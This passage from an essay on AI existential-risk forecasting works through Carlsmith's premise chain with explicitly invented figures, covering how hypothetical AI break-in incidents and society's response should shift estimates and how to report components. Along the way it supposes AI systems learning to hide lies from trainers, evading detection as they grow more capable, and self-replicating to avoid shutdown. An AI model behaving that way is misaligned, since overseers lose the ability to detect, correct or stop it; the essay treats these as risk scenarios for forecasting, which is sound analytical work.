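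Thorstad also reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is limited evidence of how an agent will behave during a task, and a real break-in is better evidence.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is much harder and a 60% chance if it isn't. The forecaster then multiplies the odds on premise 3 by 1.5, which raises its probability from 40% to 50% and the original product from 5.1% to 6.4%.

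If a break-in cost $100 million (an invented figure), it would take 10,000 of them to reach the $1 trillion threshold in premise 4, which counts the combined damage from all such failures. Even the Chernobyl disaster, at about $770 billion, would fall short on the figures Carlsmith cites. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, or 16 times the threshold.

Small incidents can also make premises 4 and 5 less likely, because they give people warning while there is time to act. After an incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might agree on limits. Carlsmith already assumed there would be such warnings when he put premise 4 at 65%, but he didn't know whether people would respond adequately.

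He gives three reasons why this might not be enough. First, people can recognise a problem without solving it. For example, penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that its trainers would detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings may become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later.

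The table shows how much the response matters, again using invented figures. It keeps Carlsmith's credences for premises 1, 2 and 6, and assumes a one in three chance of a strong response.

| Situation | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| After them, response unknown | 50% | 65% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Strong response | 50% | 45% | 30% | 3.3% |
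| Weak response | 50% | 75% | 43% | 8.0% |

The break-ins raise the estimate at first, but a strong response would leave it lower than before they happened. A forecaster should therefore update on the incidents and then again on the response. A later period without incidents would be less reassuring if the systems had become better at avoiding detection.

### What decisions need

A single combined figure is enough for a rough comparison of expected value, for example between spending on AI risk and spending on pandemic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a government relying on such a figure, but a charity deciding what to fund or a researcher choosing a career has to make the comparison somehow.

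A single figure is much less useful for choosing what to do about the risk. Two forecasters might both say 9.6%. One gets it from a premise chain that she fully trusts. The other has a chain estimate of 5.1%, a 30% chance that the argument is wrong and a fallback of 20%, so only 3.6 points of his total come from the chain. A research programme that halved the probability of premise 3, but did nothing in the cases where the argument is wrong, would lower her total by 4.8 points and his by only 1.8. He might prefer to spend the money on something that would help however a catastrophe came about, such as better emergency planning.

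An average can also hide the disagreement behind it. With equal weights, the final medians in the adversarial collaboration give 10.1% in a linear pool and 1.7% in a log-odds pool. Neither figure is close to either group's median, and a reader who sees only the average would not learn that one group's median is well over a hundred times the other's.

Publishing the components avoids these problems. Readers can replace a premise they dispute and update the relevant component when something happens. Carlsmith gave numbers for similar reasons. He thought they communicated his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. He also invited readers with different forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own.

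A combined estimate can seem more precise than it is. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too vague for a prediction market, but points out that very exact wording can leave out relevant scenarios. Some readers will also quote the combined estimate and ignore everything else. A short report reduces both risks if it puts the definition of catastrophe and a range beside the estimate. The following example uses Carlsmith's original credences, but its other figures are invented.

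| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Total | 6.7%, or 3.9% to 9.6% with a fallback between 1% and 20% |
| Premise chain | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, with a product of 5.1% |
| Chance that the chain is unusable | 30%, mainly because it may omit important routes |
| Fallback | 10.5%, the average of a direct estimate of 20% and a reference-class estimate of 1% |
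| Share of the total | 3.6 points from the chain and 3.1 from the fallback |
| Most disputed premise | Premise 3. The total would be 4.9% with a credence of 20% and 8.5% with 60% |
| Overlap | The same person made the chain and the direct estimate, three weeks apart |
| Test event | Evaluators find by 2030 that an AI system can replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. Chance if the chain is usable: 20%. Chance if it isn't: 50% |

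If evaluators make that finding, the chance that the chain is unusable rises from 30% to 52%, and the total rises to 7.9% before the forecaster reconsiders any of the estimates. If developers can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, the chain's estimate becomes 9.9%, and the total becomes 10.1% with the weights and fallback unchanged.

A forecaster may also come to feel, as Carlsmith did, that the total is too low without yet knowing which part to change. The report can then give the new total with the date and list the difference as "not yet assigned to a premise, the fallback or the weights". Readers would then know that the components are out of date, and the forecaster would have a reminder to revisit them.
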